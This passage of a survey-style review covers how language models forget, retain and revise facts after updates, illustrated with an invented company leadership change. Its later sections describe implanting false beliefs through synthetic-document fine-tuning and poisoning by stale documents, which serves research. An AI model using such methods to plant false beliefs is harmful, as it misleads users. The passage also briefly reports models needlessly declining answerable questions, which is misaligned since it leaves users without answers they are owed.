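where λ sets how much the old text counts. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared two versions of the second term. One was the ordinary next-token loss. The other was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions on the replay text and the updated model's.

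Developers often cannot get a model's original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. In a small experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When a frozen copy of the model generated training examples of the earlier tasks before each new task, the model forgot nothing.

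The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They gave the original model only the token that marks the start of a text, and it wrote passages that resembled its training data, such as a report of a medical trial or a retelling of Cinderella. The divergence penalty on these passages almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data. Ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar set of texts.

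Self-generated replay may protect some facts better than others. A model seldom writes about an obscure firm without a prompt, so random samples would probably contain few of last month's Brellin notices. A developer who wants to protect the facts in those notices should keep the original text for replay.

#### Replay needs spare capacity

Marek and colleagues also found a limit that replay could not remove. They trained small models on a mixture of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model initially trained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but one initially trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

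Small models with very long training may be the hardest to keep up to date, because they are already close to the limit of what they can store, which is typically about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Developers often make such models on purpose because they are cheap to run, and some were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay protects old outputs directly. Elastic weight consolidation, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, instead holds the weights that mattered most to an earlier task near their old values. In the notation of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), training on task B after task A minimises

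L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)².

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A. The importance Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, calculated by averaging the weight's squared gradient over examples from task A. The parameter λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Each weight's penalty acts like a spring pulling it back towards its old value, and a larger Fᵢ makes the spring stiffer.

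The penalty has the same form as the estimate of interference above, with Fᵢ in place of the curvature. In that example, changing the first weight would incur 400 times the penalty of changing the second by the same amount, so training would change mainly the second. The developer no longer needs to train on old examples but must store two extra numbers for every weight.

The formula's weakness is that it treats each weight separately, although weights act together. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a weight-by-weight estimate of this kind with the measured change in a model's output. The estimate was too low by a factor of 16 for small random changes and 383 for the largest ones. Importance scores can still help choose which weights to protect, but they are poor predictors of how much damage an update will do.

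### Smaller and more separate updates

A simpler precaution is to lower the learning rate, so that each training step changes the model less. Marek and colleagues found that this reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns, but that dividing the rate by ten required about ten times as many steps. With replay, the model forgot little even at a high rate.

Restricting an update to a LoRA adapter protects less predictably against forgetting. In the same study, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when a model with 205 million weights was trained on mathematical text. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found that LoRA often reduced both forgetting and learning. An adapter affects every input, so even a low-rank one can change the model's behavior substantially. Sparse memory separates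 new material more effectively.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that what matters is how far the model's outputs move, not how far its weights move. They propose an empirical law in which forgetting depends on

average over new-task prompts x of KL(p_old(· | x) ‖ p_new(· | x)).

A developer can estimate how much an updated model may have forgotten by measuring the divergence between its output probabilities and the original model's. This measurement requires only the new task, so the developer doesn't have to list everything the model might forget.

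One study compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The study trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use under dozens of settings, then evaluated it on six unrelated tests. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated tests barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

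The researchers examined the cause more closely in a small image classifier. It learned to identify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second set of images. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, even when they used the importance scores from elastic weight consolidation. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

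In the most convincing test, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated the set of correct labels that required the smallest change in the network's output, then fine-tuned on those labels without reinforcement learning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting only by keeping outputs close to the original.

#### Why a model's own answers keep it close

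Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers. The model gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning samples from these probabilities and rewards both good answers, so in an ideal case they end up at 0.75 and 0.25, in the same ratio as before. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is

0.75 log(0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 log(0.25 / 0.1) ≈ 0.92.

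A fine-tuning dataset might contain only the second answer. Raising that answer's probability from 0.1 to 1 gives a divergence of log(1 / 0.1), or about 2.30, with no gain in accuracy. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal use this direction of the divergence in their proof, and it predicted forgetting almost as well as the direction in their law.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They attributed the advantage to training on the model's own current answers. Fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but writing them only once, before training, was not enough.

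#### Limits of the law

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to a new fact. If a model gives "Ines" a probability of 0.001 after "Brellin has been run by", it will produce the right name about once in a thousand attempts, so there are almost no correct answers to reward. Learning the fact also requires a large change in the model's output for that question, so training can only aim to limit changes to its other outputs.

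A model that stays close to its original behaviour on the new task may still forget some old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that depends on the divergence on the old task's prompts. Testing a model with questions about Brellin may therefore reveal little about whether it still knows chemistry. Self-distillation has a further weakness, because the teacher may favour different answers from the model's own. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calculates how much extra forgetting this mismatch should cause if the law holds.

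Still, the evidence for low forgetting in language models extends beyond the original experiments. *CFA* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to four text-only models and found much less forgetting than in models that also process images.

#### A version for documents

To train on plain documents, which come with no questions or rewards, Padmanabhan and colleagues adapted the idea of staying close to the original model. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts, is a form of context distillation. A frozen teacher predicts a sentence of the document given all the earlier sentences, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing those sentences. With the Brellin notice, the teacher would see the first sentence, about the appointment, before predicting the one about glimps, and the student would have to make the same prediction without it.

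This method gave the best balance of learning and retention among the methods tested on 3,226 biomedical documents and 5,000 invented news items. In one comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the instruction-following score by nearly 15 points and the mathematics score by more than 25. With the new method, both losses stayed under 5 points and the model learned more.

Fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the model had gained after its initial training on plain text, such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. Broad factual knowledge hardly declined. The more a skill had improved after the initial training, the more it declined during fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Training on plain documents seems to return a model partway to its state before those improvements.

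Adding a divergence penalty to ordinary fine-tuning did not help much in these experiments, although it worked very well for Marek. The choice of text may explain the difference, because a penalty can preserve only the behavior that its text brings out. Marek applied the penalty to a broad sample of replay text, while Padmanabhan describes penalizing changes during fine-tuning but mentions no replay text.

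### Twenty facts, one at a time

Most of these experiments train a model once or a few times, but a reading module would update it again and again. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested repeated updates in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, the latest version of the study that used the five kinds of question. They wrote twenty invented facts into a Qwen3 model, one at a time. In the main setup, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before writing the next one.

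Some runs repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats, while others used 24 varied restatements. After the twentieth write, under strict grading, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts in the runs with repeated statements and 46% in the runs with varied restatements. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Distillation gave intermediate results. The model kept 13% of the earlier facts when it trained on fixed answers and 27% to 31% when it trained on its own answers. The form of the training data therefore mattered more than the training method, and even the best recipe lost more than half of the earlier facts within twenty writes.

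#### Later writes decide what survives

Varied examples may have helped by making the model store each fact more securely at the start. To check, O'Neill and colleagues changed the training data for the earlier and later facts separately, and found that the data for the later facts had the larger effect. Whether the model remembers last month's notice therefore depends more on how the developer trains it on the Brellin notice than on how they trained it on last month's.

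The researchers also tried to keep the updates apart. They left every adapter in place and added a penalty to the training of each new one:

λ Σ ‖AᵢAₖᵀ‖², summed over all earlier adapters i.

Aₖ is the first matrix of the new adapter, and its rows determine which input directions the adapter responds to. The penalty is zero when these rows are at right angles to those of all earlier adapters. With the penalty, the adapters overlapped less, but the model did not retain the earlier facts any better. Adapters with different input directions can still interfere, since two of them can respond to different parts of the same question and both change its answer.

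#### Traces of the lost facts

Many of the forgotten facts still affected the model's predictions. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact, on a scale where 0 was its value in the original model and 1 was its value just after the fact was written into the model. Among facts taught through repeated statements that the model could no longer give in answer to any question, the median was still 0.69.

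For example, suppose a write raises the log-probability of "The head of Brellin is Ines Okoye" from −40 to −5. If the model later keeps only 69% of that gain, the log-probability falls to about −15.9. The statement is still far more likely than before the write, but roughly 50,000 times less likely than just after it. Keeping that much of the gain makes complete erasure unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model could recover the answer.

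The wrong answers also suggest that the model lost access to these facts. Of 327 wrong answers about them, 68.8% contained something from a fact written later. The model seems to have learned to answer many questions with recent material. After the Brellin notice, it might name Ines Okoye as the head of several other firms.

#### Damage to other abilities

The writes also harmed the model more generally. After twenty writes using varied examples, the better of the two recipes, its average score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The questions tested school mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions about format. The model also became somewhat worse at using a fact supplied in the prompt, with accuracy on application and composition questions falling from 83.3% to 73.9%.

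A hundred questions give only a rough measure, but a fall of nearly 19 points is too large to ignore. O'Neill and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the loss of earlier facts comes from this broader decline. Other caveats concern the facts and the updates:

- The invented facts deliberately contradicted what the model already believed, and models may learn such facts differently from facts that fit their knowledge.
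- Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, even with the same number of training steps. Some of the benefit of variety may come from smaller updates.
- The evidence of surviving knowledge rests on one statement per fact.

SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages also declined as Zweiger and colleagues updated it on new ones, but it did not collapse. SEAL's training had not rewarded retention, and the researchers suggest penalising self-edits that damage earlier knowledge.

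### Sixteen months of new web pages

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result with a different kind of update. They continued pretraining six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. For most of the models, this period ran from March 2024 to mid-2025. The main collection contained 6 billion tokens of educational text. They tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about news from before and after the cutoff.

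Five of the six models improved on the newer events, and five improved on the older ones. The average gain was 0.043 for newer events and 0.027 for older ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's average score on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original average. The largest drop on any single test was 0.06, on commonsense questions.

Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new collection had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest were return visits to known pages, some of which had changed. Training on the new collection therefore repeated much of what the models had probably read before, and Öncel and colleagues give this as the main reason for the gains on older events. They did not test this explanation by removing the repeated pages. They argue that removing them would be impractical for most models, whose original training data is secret, and that real updates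 would contain the same overlap.

#### Losses behind the gains

The averages hide a lot of forgetting. This table shows how answers to true-or-false questions about older events changed, as a percentage of all such questions:

| Model | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 |
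| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 |

These figures measure plain accuracy, while the overall scores give rare and common answers equal weight. This is why five models can improve on the overall scores when only four improve in the table.

Across 191 comparisons, the share of answers lost was about 0.6 times the share gained, plus 2.5 percentage points. An update that corrected 20% of the answers would typically spoil 14.5%. Öncel and colleagues attribute this relationship to facts that share weights. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

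Random guessing may inflate both columns. A model that guessed on every true-or-false question before and after training would change from right to wrong on a quarter of them and from wrong to right on another quarter. Losses on the multiple-choice questions about older events were mostly smaller, from 1.6% to 11.7%. Even so, a company that checked only the average could deploy an update that made the model fail hundreds of questions it used to answer correctly.

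### How much room is left

A model can also lose the ability to learn more. Liu and colleagues could measure this by using compressed models that store each weight as one of 16 codes. Each code stands for a small interval of values, and their method moves a weight only within its interval, so rounding the updated weights always gives back the released file. In the main sequence, they merged each update into the weights before the next one, which could then move each weight only the remaining distance to the edge of its interval.

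They taught Qwen3-1.7B four sets of 500 invented facts in a row. Each update left 82.5% of the room that the previous one had. If the amount a model learns is proportional to the available room, the gains form a geometric series:

total = a(1 + β + β² + …) = a / (1 − β).

Here β is 0.825 and the first gain, a, is 50.9% of a 500-fact set, so a / (1 − β) is 0.509 / 0.175, or about 2.9 sets. Liu and colleagues report 292% of a set, which is about 1,460 facts and 5.7 times the first gain. The model would use 90% of this capacity in the first twelve updates.

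The prediction is close to what they measured:

| Set | Predicted recall just after training | Measured recall just after training | Recall after all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.9% | 50.9% | 15.7% |
| Second | 42.0% | 42.7% | 13.1% |
| Third | 34.6% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| Fourth | 28.6% | 29.7% | 29.7% |

The sum counts everything the model ever learns, including what it later forgets. The model's recall of each of the four sets when it was new added up to 159% of a set, or nearly 800 facts. By the end, the model could recall only 385 facts in total, or 77% of a set.

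Lack of room is also not the main cause of the decline. In a separate six-set sequence, the gains fell from 54.8% to 18.2%. When Liu and colleagues kept each interval fully available throughout, the gains still fell from 54.6% to 27.1%, so restoring the room recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The series describes the slowdown well, but its premise that learning depends only on room is wrong. The total also varied between runs, from 231% to 339%.

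Replay had a much larger effect on retention. When half the training material in each later update came from earlier sets, the model kept 84.8% of what it had first learned from the first set, compared with 19.3% without replay. Average recall across all 3,000 facts rose from 12.6% to 31.0%, still below the 61.2% reached by training on all the facts at once. But replay did not stop the decline in new learning, and the last set still gained only 18.5%.

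### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the encouraging and discouraging results is probably how much old material the updates contain. Öncel's web collection contained many familiar pages, while each of O'Neill's updates covered only one fact. Liu changed only the amount of replay, and retention of the first set more than quadrupled, which is stronger evidence than comparing unrelated studies.

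Forgetting also depends on the breadth of the new training text. Training for twenty-four steps on one sentence rewards a model for giving the same answer to every question, which appears to explain the wrong answers in O'Neill's experiment. Training on a collection of 6 billion tokens about thousands of subjects doesn't have this effect. Varied examples reduce the pressure to repeat one answer, and training on many notices together would too.

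Spare capacity helps explain the differences between models. In Öncel's study, models trained on less text for their size tended to learn more from the new pages. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion weights and up to 9 trillion tokens of earlier training, was the only one to get worse on both older and newer events. These results agree with Marek's experiments, although the model families also differ in many other ways.

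O'Neill's test was also harder, because the model had to produce the right answer in its own words, while Öncel's only had to choose between options. A model that has lost access to a fact might fail the first test and still pass the second, so the difference in forgetting between the two studies is probably smaller than the difference in scores.

For Brellin, this favours collecting notices and training on them in batches, with older notices and general text mixed in. The developer would then compare answers question by question as well as on average. It is uncertain whether replay could also make immediate, single-fact updates safe. Repeating O'Neill's twenty writes with replay text in each one would test this directly.

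## Keeping old and new beliefs consistent

A model might answer "Ines Okoye" when a user asks who runs Brellin, then draft a contract for Paul Reiss to sign as the firm's head. A system is consistent if its answers agree with one another, meaning that they could all be true together. Consistency is different from truth, since a model that has never read the notice and always names Reiss is consistent but out of date. It also differs from retention. A model that learns about Okoye and keeps every old belief about Reiss has forgotten nothing, yet it now contradicts itself. (A model's "belief" here means an answer that it gives or relies on.)

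The notice affects different answers in different ways:

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Who succeeded Paul Reiss at Brellin? | Nobody yet | Ines Okoye |
| Who signs Brellin's contracts? | Paul Reiss | Ines Okoye, if signing is part of the head's job |
| Who ran Brellin last year? | Paul Reiss | Paul Reiss |
| What do Brellin's engineers work on? | Whatever the model knew | The same |
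| Does Paul Reiss work at Brellin? | Yes | Unknown |

### The theory of belief revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of how to change beliefs in 1985, now called AGM after their initials. As *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) explains, the theory represents beliefs as a logical theory, K, and new information as a sentence, a. It has three operations:

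- **Expansion**, K + a, adds the sentence and everything that follows from it, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ a, gives up a belief without adopting its opposite.
- **Revision**, K * a, adds the sentence and removes whatever would contradict it.

*ZX-Calculus* (2026), a paper on formal logic, gives the equation that connects them:

K * a = (K ÷ not-a) + a.

For Brellin, the system first gives up the belief that Okoye does not run the firm, then adds that she does.

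Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, describes the rules for revising beliefs. The revised set of beliefs must contain the new belief. It may contain nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new one and their consequences, and it must be free of contradiction if the new belief is logically possible. The guiding idea is to give up as little as possible.

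In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction makes a whole set of beliefs useless. Contradictions in a language model have less obvious effects. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes conflicts within a model's weights that show up as different answers to the same question when it is phrased differently.

The rules do not always determine what to give up. Suppose a system believes three things:

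1. Paul Reiss runs Brellin.
2. Only the head of Brellin signs its contracts.
3. Paul Reiss signs Brellin's contracts.

The notice rules out the first belief, and the other two then contradict each other. The system could give up the third and expect Okoye to sign. Or it could give up the second, because Reiss may have moved to a job in which he still signs. Either way it gives up one of the two beliefs, and the notice doesn't mention contracts, so the system needs some further ranking of its beliefs to choose between them, for example one that puts a firm's general rules above facts about one employee.

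Reasons can supply such a ranking. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) recounts that truth maintenance systems, which date from 1979, keep track of what justifies each belief. If the system inferred that Reiss signs contracts from the fact that he was head, it should drop the inference when it drops that fact. If it saw his signature on a contract dated last week, it should probably keep the belief. A database could store such reasons beside each record, but a language model's weights contain no separate record of them.

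### Tests of implied facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, the test that made this problem prominent. It has 4,000 changes to facts, half of them recent additions to Wikidata and half invented, with about 19 to 27 questions per change. The researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose original facts the model had known beforehand. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-2 with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which uses a trained network to turn gradients into small edits:

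| Type of question | Example for Brellin | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who succeeded Paul Reiss? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| New fact, then a fact about the new person | Where did the head of Brellin study? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Fact about something else, then the new fact | Who runs the firm that maintains the city's pumps? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Fact that should stay the same | In which city is Brellin? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

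The edits generalized to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. In a sample of ROME's failures on three models, the model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. More often, it output a refusal or a different wrong answer.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. GPT-3 averaged 78% to 90% this way, but only 31% to 69% on logical consequences, where it often declined to answer. The test remains difficult for smaller models. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared several methods on the same subjects, and retrieval scored highest, but only 0.40 on GPT-J and 0.44 on Qwen2.5-7B.

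#### Changes of leadership

Many editing tests use absurd changes, which makes failures hard to interpret. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from realistic changes, such as an invented person becoming a company's chief executive. Its method is a form of context distillation in which the teacher model reads a short background story about the change. The training questions, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?", require the new fact as an intermediate step.

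This table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-32B answered correctly. The last two columns use the same questions, but in the last one the model could reason step by step.

| Method | New fact, reworded question | Question that depends on the fact | Question that depends on two or three new facts | Same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
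| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Distillation on direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 84.4 |
| Distillation on questions that use the fact | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 99.0 |

Models edited with ROME and AlphaEdit answered the original form of the question correctly 90.3% and 96.5% of the time, so a good score on "Who runs Brellin?" is very weak evidence that the contract will name the right person. Ordinary fine-tuning looks adequate until a question combines several new facts.

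When the teacher received only a bare statement of the fact, without the background story, its reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user wanted it to use a fact that conflicted with the real world. Students trained on such reasoning treated the fact as a temporary assumption.

Gao and colleagues also used an existing test that separates six kinds of reasoning, again with Qwen3-32B and without step-by-step reasoning:

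| Kind of reasoning | ROME | AlphaEdit | Fine-tuning | Distillation on questions that use the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative (which is the largest?) | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 70.2 |
| Comparison | 41.1 | 58.4 | 31.1 | 86.9 |
| Counting | 21.7 | 48.7 | 29.2 | 76.5 |
| Sorting | 19.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 78.7 |
| Aggregation | 28.7 | 45.3 | 30.7 | 84.0 |
| Subtraction | 37.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 83.1 |

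Every method in the table did worst on superlatives. One plausible reason is that the model has to recall every candidate correctly, including those the update did not mention.

#### Consequences that no text states

Some implications are matters of judgement, such as how a typhoon will affect tourism. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented 41 sets of events for 2030 to 2035 and gave three models 542 facts about them. The two best methods that put facts in the prompt scored 90.9% on single facts but 32.7% on their consequences.

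The researchers' own method, Synapse, trains a model on synthetic articles and then on pairs of answers. The better answer in each pair reasons from the new fact, while the worse one is outdated, invented or an unnecessary refusal. Overall accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 73.7%, ten percentage points above the best prompting method, and most of the advantage came from questions about the consequences of new facts. In the results of Lampinen and Park, by contrast, putting text in the prompt worked better than training on it. But in this comparison the prompted models declined to answer 44% of the questions about consequences, and Synapse's training had included similar questions and penalised needless refusals. Synapse was worse than prompting at exact figures, such as wind speeds, until Zheng and colleagues added ten retrieved facts to the prompt.

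An update can also change answers that it should leave alone. In a separate test with 100 false facts, a model trained only on questions about the changes was 76% accurate on new questions whose answers should change, but 10% accurate on questions whose answers should not. Adding examples of answers that should stay the same raised accuracy on the second group to 52%, close to the 54% of a model trained on neither kind of example, without lowering accuracy on the first. For Brellin, the training material should therefore include questions whose answers stay the same, such as who ran the firm last year.

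*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating a fact could turn correct answers wrong as far as five links away from it. This long-range damage was more persistent in larger models.

### Deductive closure training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had a model work out the implications of a text before training on it. The name refers to the deductive closure of a set of statements, which is everything that follows from them. The method has four steps:

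1. The model reads a seed statement and writes statements that it implies and statements that contradict it.
2. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. Software considers every way of labelling the statements true or false and discards the inconsistent ones. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false.
4. Software picks the most probable labelling that remains, and the model trains on the statements it labels true.

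The probability of a labelling is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Suppose a model that has read only the old articles gives these probabilities of being true:

- **Seed:** "Ines Okoye now runs Brellin", 0.1.
- **Implication:** "Paul Reiss no longer runs Brellin", 0.2.
- **Contradiction:** "Paul Reiss still runs Brellin", 0.9.

If the seed is true, the only consistent labelling has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002. If the seed is false, the other two labels can each be true or false, and the most probable labelling has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The software would therefore reject the notice and train the model to believe more firmly in Reiss. The method makes beliefs agree with one another, so when the model's starting beliefs are wrong, it can produce a set of beliefs that is consistent but wrong.

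To update a model from a trusted text, Akyürek and colleagues therefore fix the seed as true, which leaves only the first labelling. Someone must decide in advance that the text is reliable.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B. Without any outside text, the method raised accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%, compared with 77.5% without the consistency check. Given pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, the model called both true 19.2% of the time, down from 34.4%. On questions that required reasoning from new facts, the method scored 30.0% with ten new facts and 15.4% with a thousand, compared with 0.7% and 4.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also partly overcame the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A".

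Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee good implications. Akyürek and colleagues found that only 30% to 36% of the implications in a sample followed strictly, although most were plausible. Given the false statement that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model generated the statement that he was born in Finland. Having the model check its own output raised the share of valid statements in another sample from 74% to 82%, but discarded about two thirds of them. The researchers warn that the method could perpetuate a model's hallucinations.

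### Facts that expire

A system can avoid many contradictions by storing dates with its facts. For example, "Reiss ran Brellin in February" and "Okoye has run Brellin since March" do not conflict. The Brellin notice omits the year, so the reading module must take it from the publication date while that is still available. It can then give Reiss's record an end date and Okoye's a start date.

Few facts come with a known end date. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice that their memories are out of date, uses a model to estimate how long a statement will apply. The model can calculate when a condition that lasts "for 6 weeks" will end, but it has to use common sense to estimate how long an urgent deadline will apply. A move to a new city should apply far into the future.

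*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) instead estimates a shelf life, τ, for each kind of fact from how often new values replace old ones. In its medical example, τ is 4 days for blood pressure, 98 days for a treatment and 3,847 days for a genetic mutation. A search program could multiply each record's score by e^(−age/τ). A treatment recorded 130 days ago would keep 27% of its score, and a mutation recorded 160 days ago would keep 96%. For a fact such as who heads a firm, τ could indicate when to check again, but not whether someone new has taken over.

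Testers also need to know when each fact was true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers with a full history of who held each post, using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. The history makes it possible to distinguish an outdated answer, such as "Paul Reiss", from a name that appears nowhere in it. *Engram Injection* (2026) similarly tests dated facts in a model's weights by asking the same question for a time before the change and a time after it, and checking that the likelier answer changes accordingly.

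A model may not use a date attached to a text. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on 50 cases in which newer evidence reversed an earlier conclusion. Each model saw the same old evidence twice, once with the current date set before the reversal and once after. Dates alone made little difference. When the text also stated the period in which the evidence applied, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases. A Llama model with 70 billion weights did so in 47 cases when the period was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. A record that reads "head of Brellin until March" is therefore much safer than an old article with a date at the top.

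### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Retrieval often gives a model text that contradicts what it learned in training, and which one it should trust depends on which is newer. The model should follow a notice published after its training data was collected, but ignore an old article if its weights already contain a later change. *Stale-Document Poisoning* found that outdated documents could make a model give wrong answers to questions it answered correctly without them.

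Older experiments gave conflicting results on whether models answer from memory or from the text in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the text 96% of the time. The first study only swapped names in a passage, while the second used fluent text written to support the new answer. The quality of the text seems to explain the difference. Newer models can also rely too much on the prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

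Models can also make the opposite error and give too little weight to text in the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that such text is least persuasive for facts that change often, which are the facts retrieval is meant to update. Training can also weaken a model's use of its prompt. Park and colleagues found that as models learned news through fine-tuning, they often became worse at answering questions with that news in the prompt, although longer training frequently reversed the loss.

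### How firmly models hold trained-in facts

An update is of limited use if a model abandons it when a user objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with false facts, which ensured that the models could not have learned them elsewhere as true. They used synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. A language model writes a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true.
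2. It turns the description into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revises them.
3. The researchers train a LoRA adapter on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

In the main experiments, the researchers put 24 facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For comparison, they also tried persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included direct questions as well as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

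Prompting and training on synthetic documents both affected the model's answers on such indirect tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. To test the beliefs under pressure, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave in, but models trained on documents mostly kept the belief and often argued back.

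Plausibility had a large effect:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Firm |
| Event before the cutoff | A golfer turned down a rival league in 2022 | Firm |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Mostly firm, but internally distinct from true facts |
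| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile |

Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It missed all of the false events set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it. It detected most of the other falsehoods, though a model may represent a falsehood differently from a true statement and still believe it. The Brellin change is a plausible event after the cutoff, which suggests that a model could learn it firmly.

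#### Longer reasoning

Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a new fact conflicts with an old one. But when Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, they found almost no effect on its belief in six implanted facts. The model sometimes recalled that 350°F was the usual advice and still chose the implanted 450°F.

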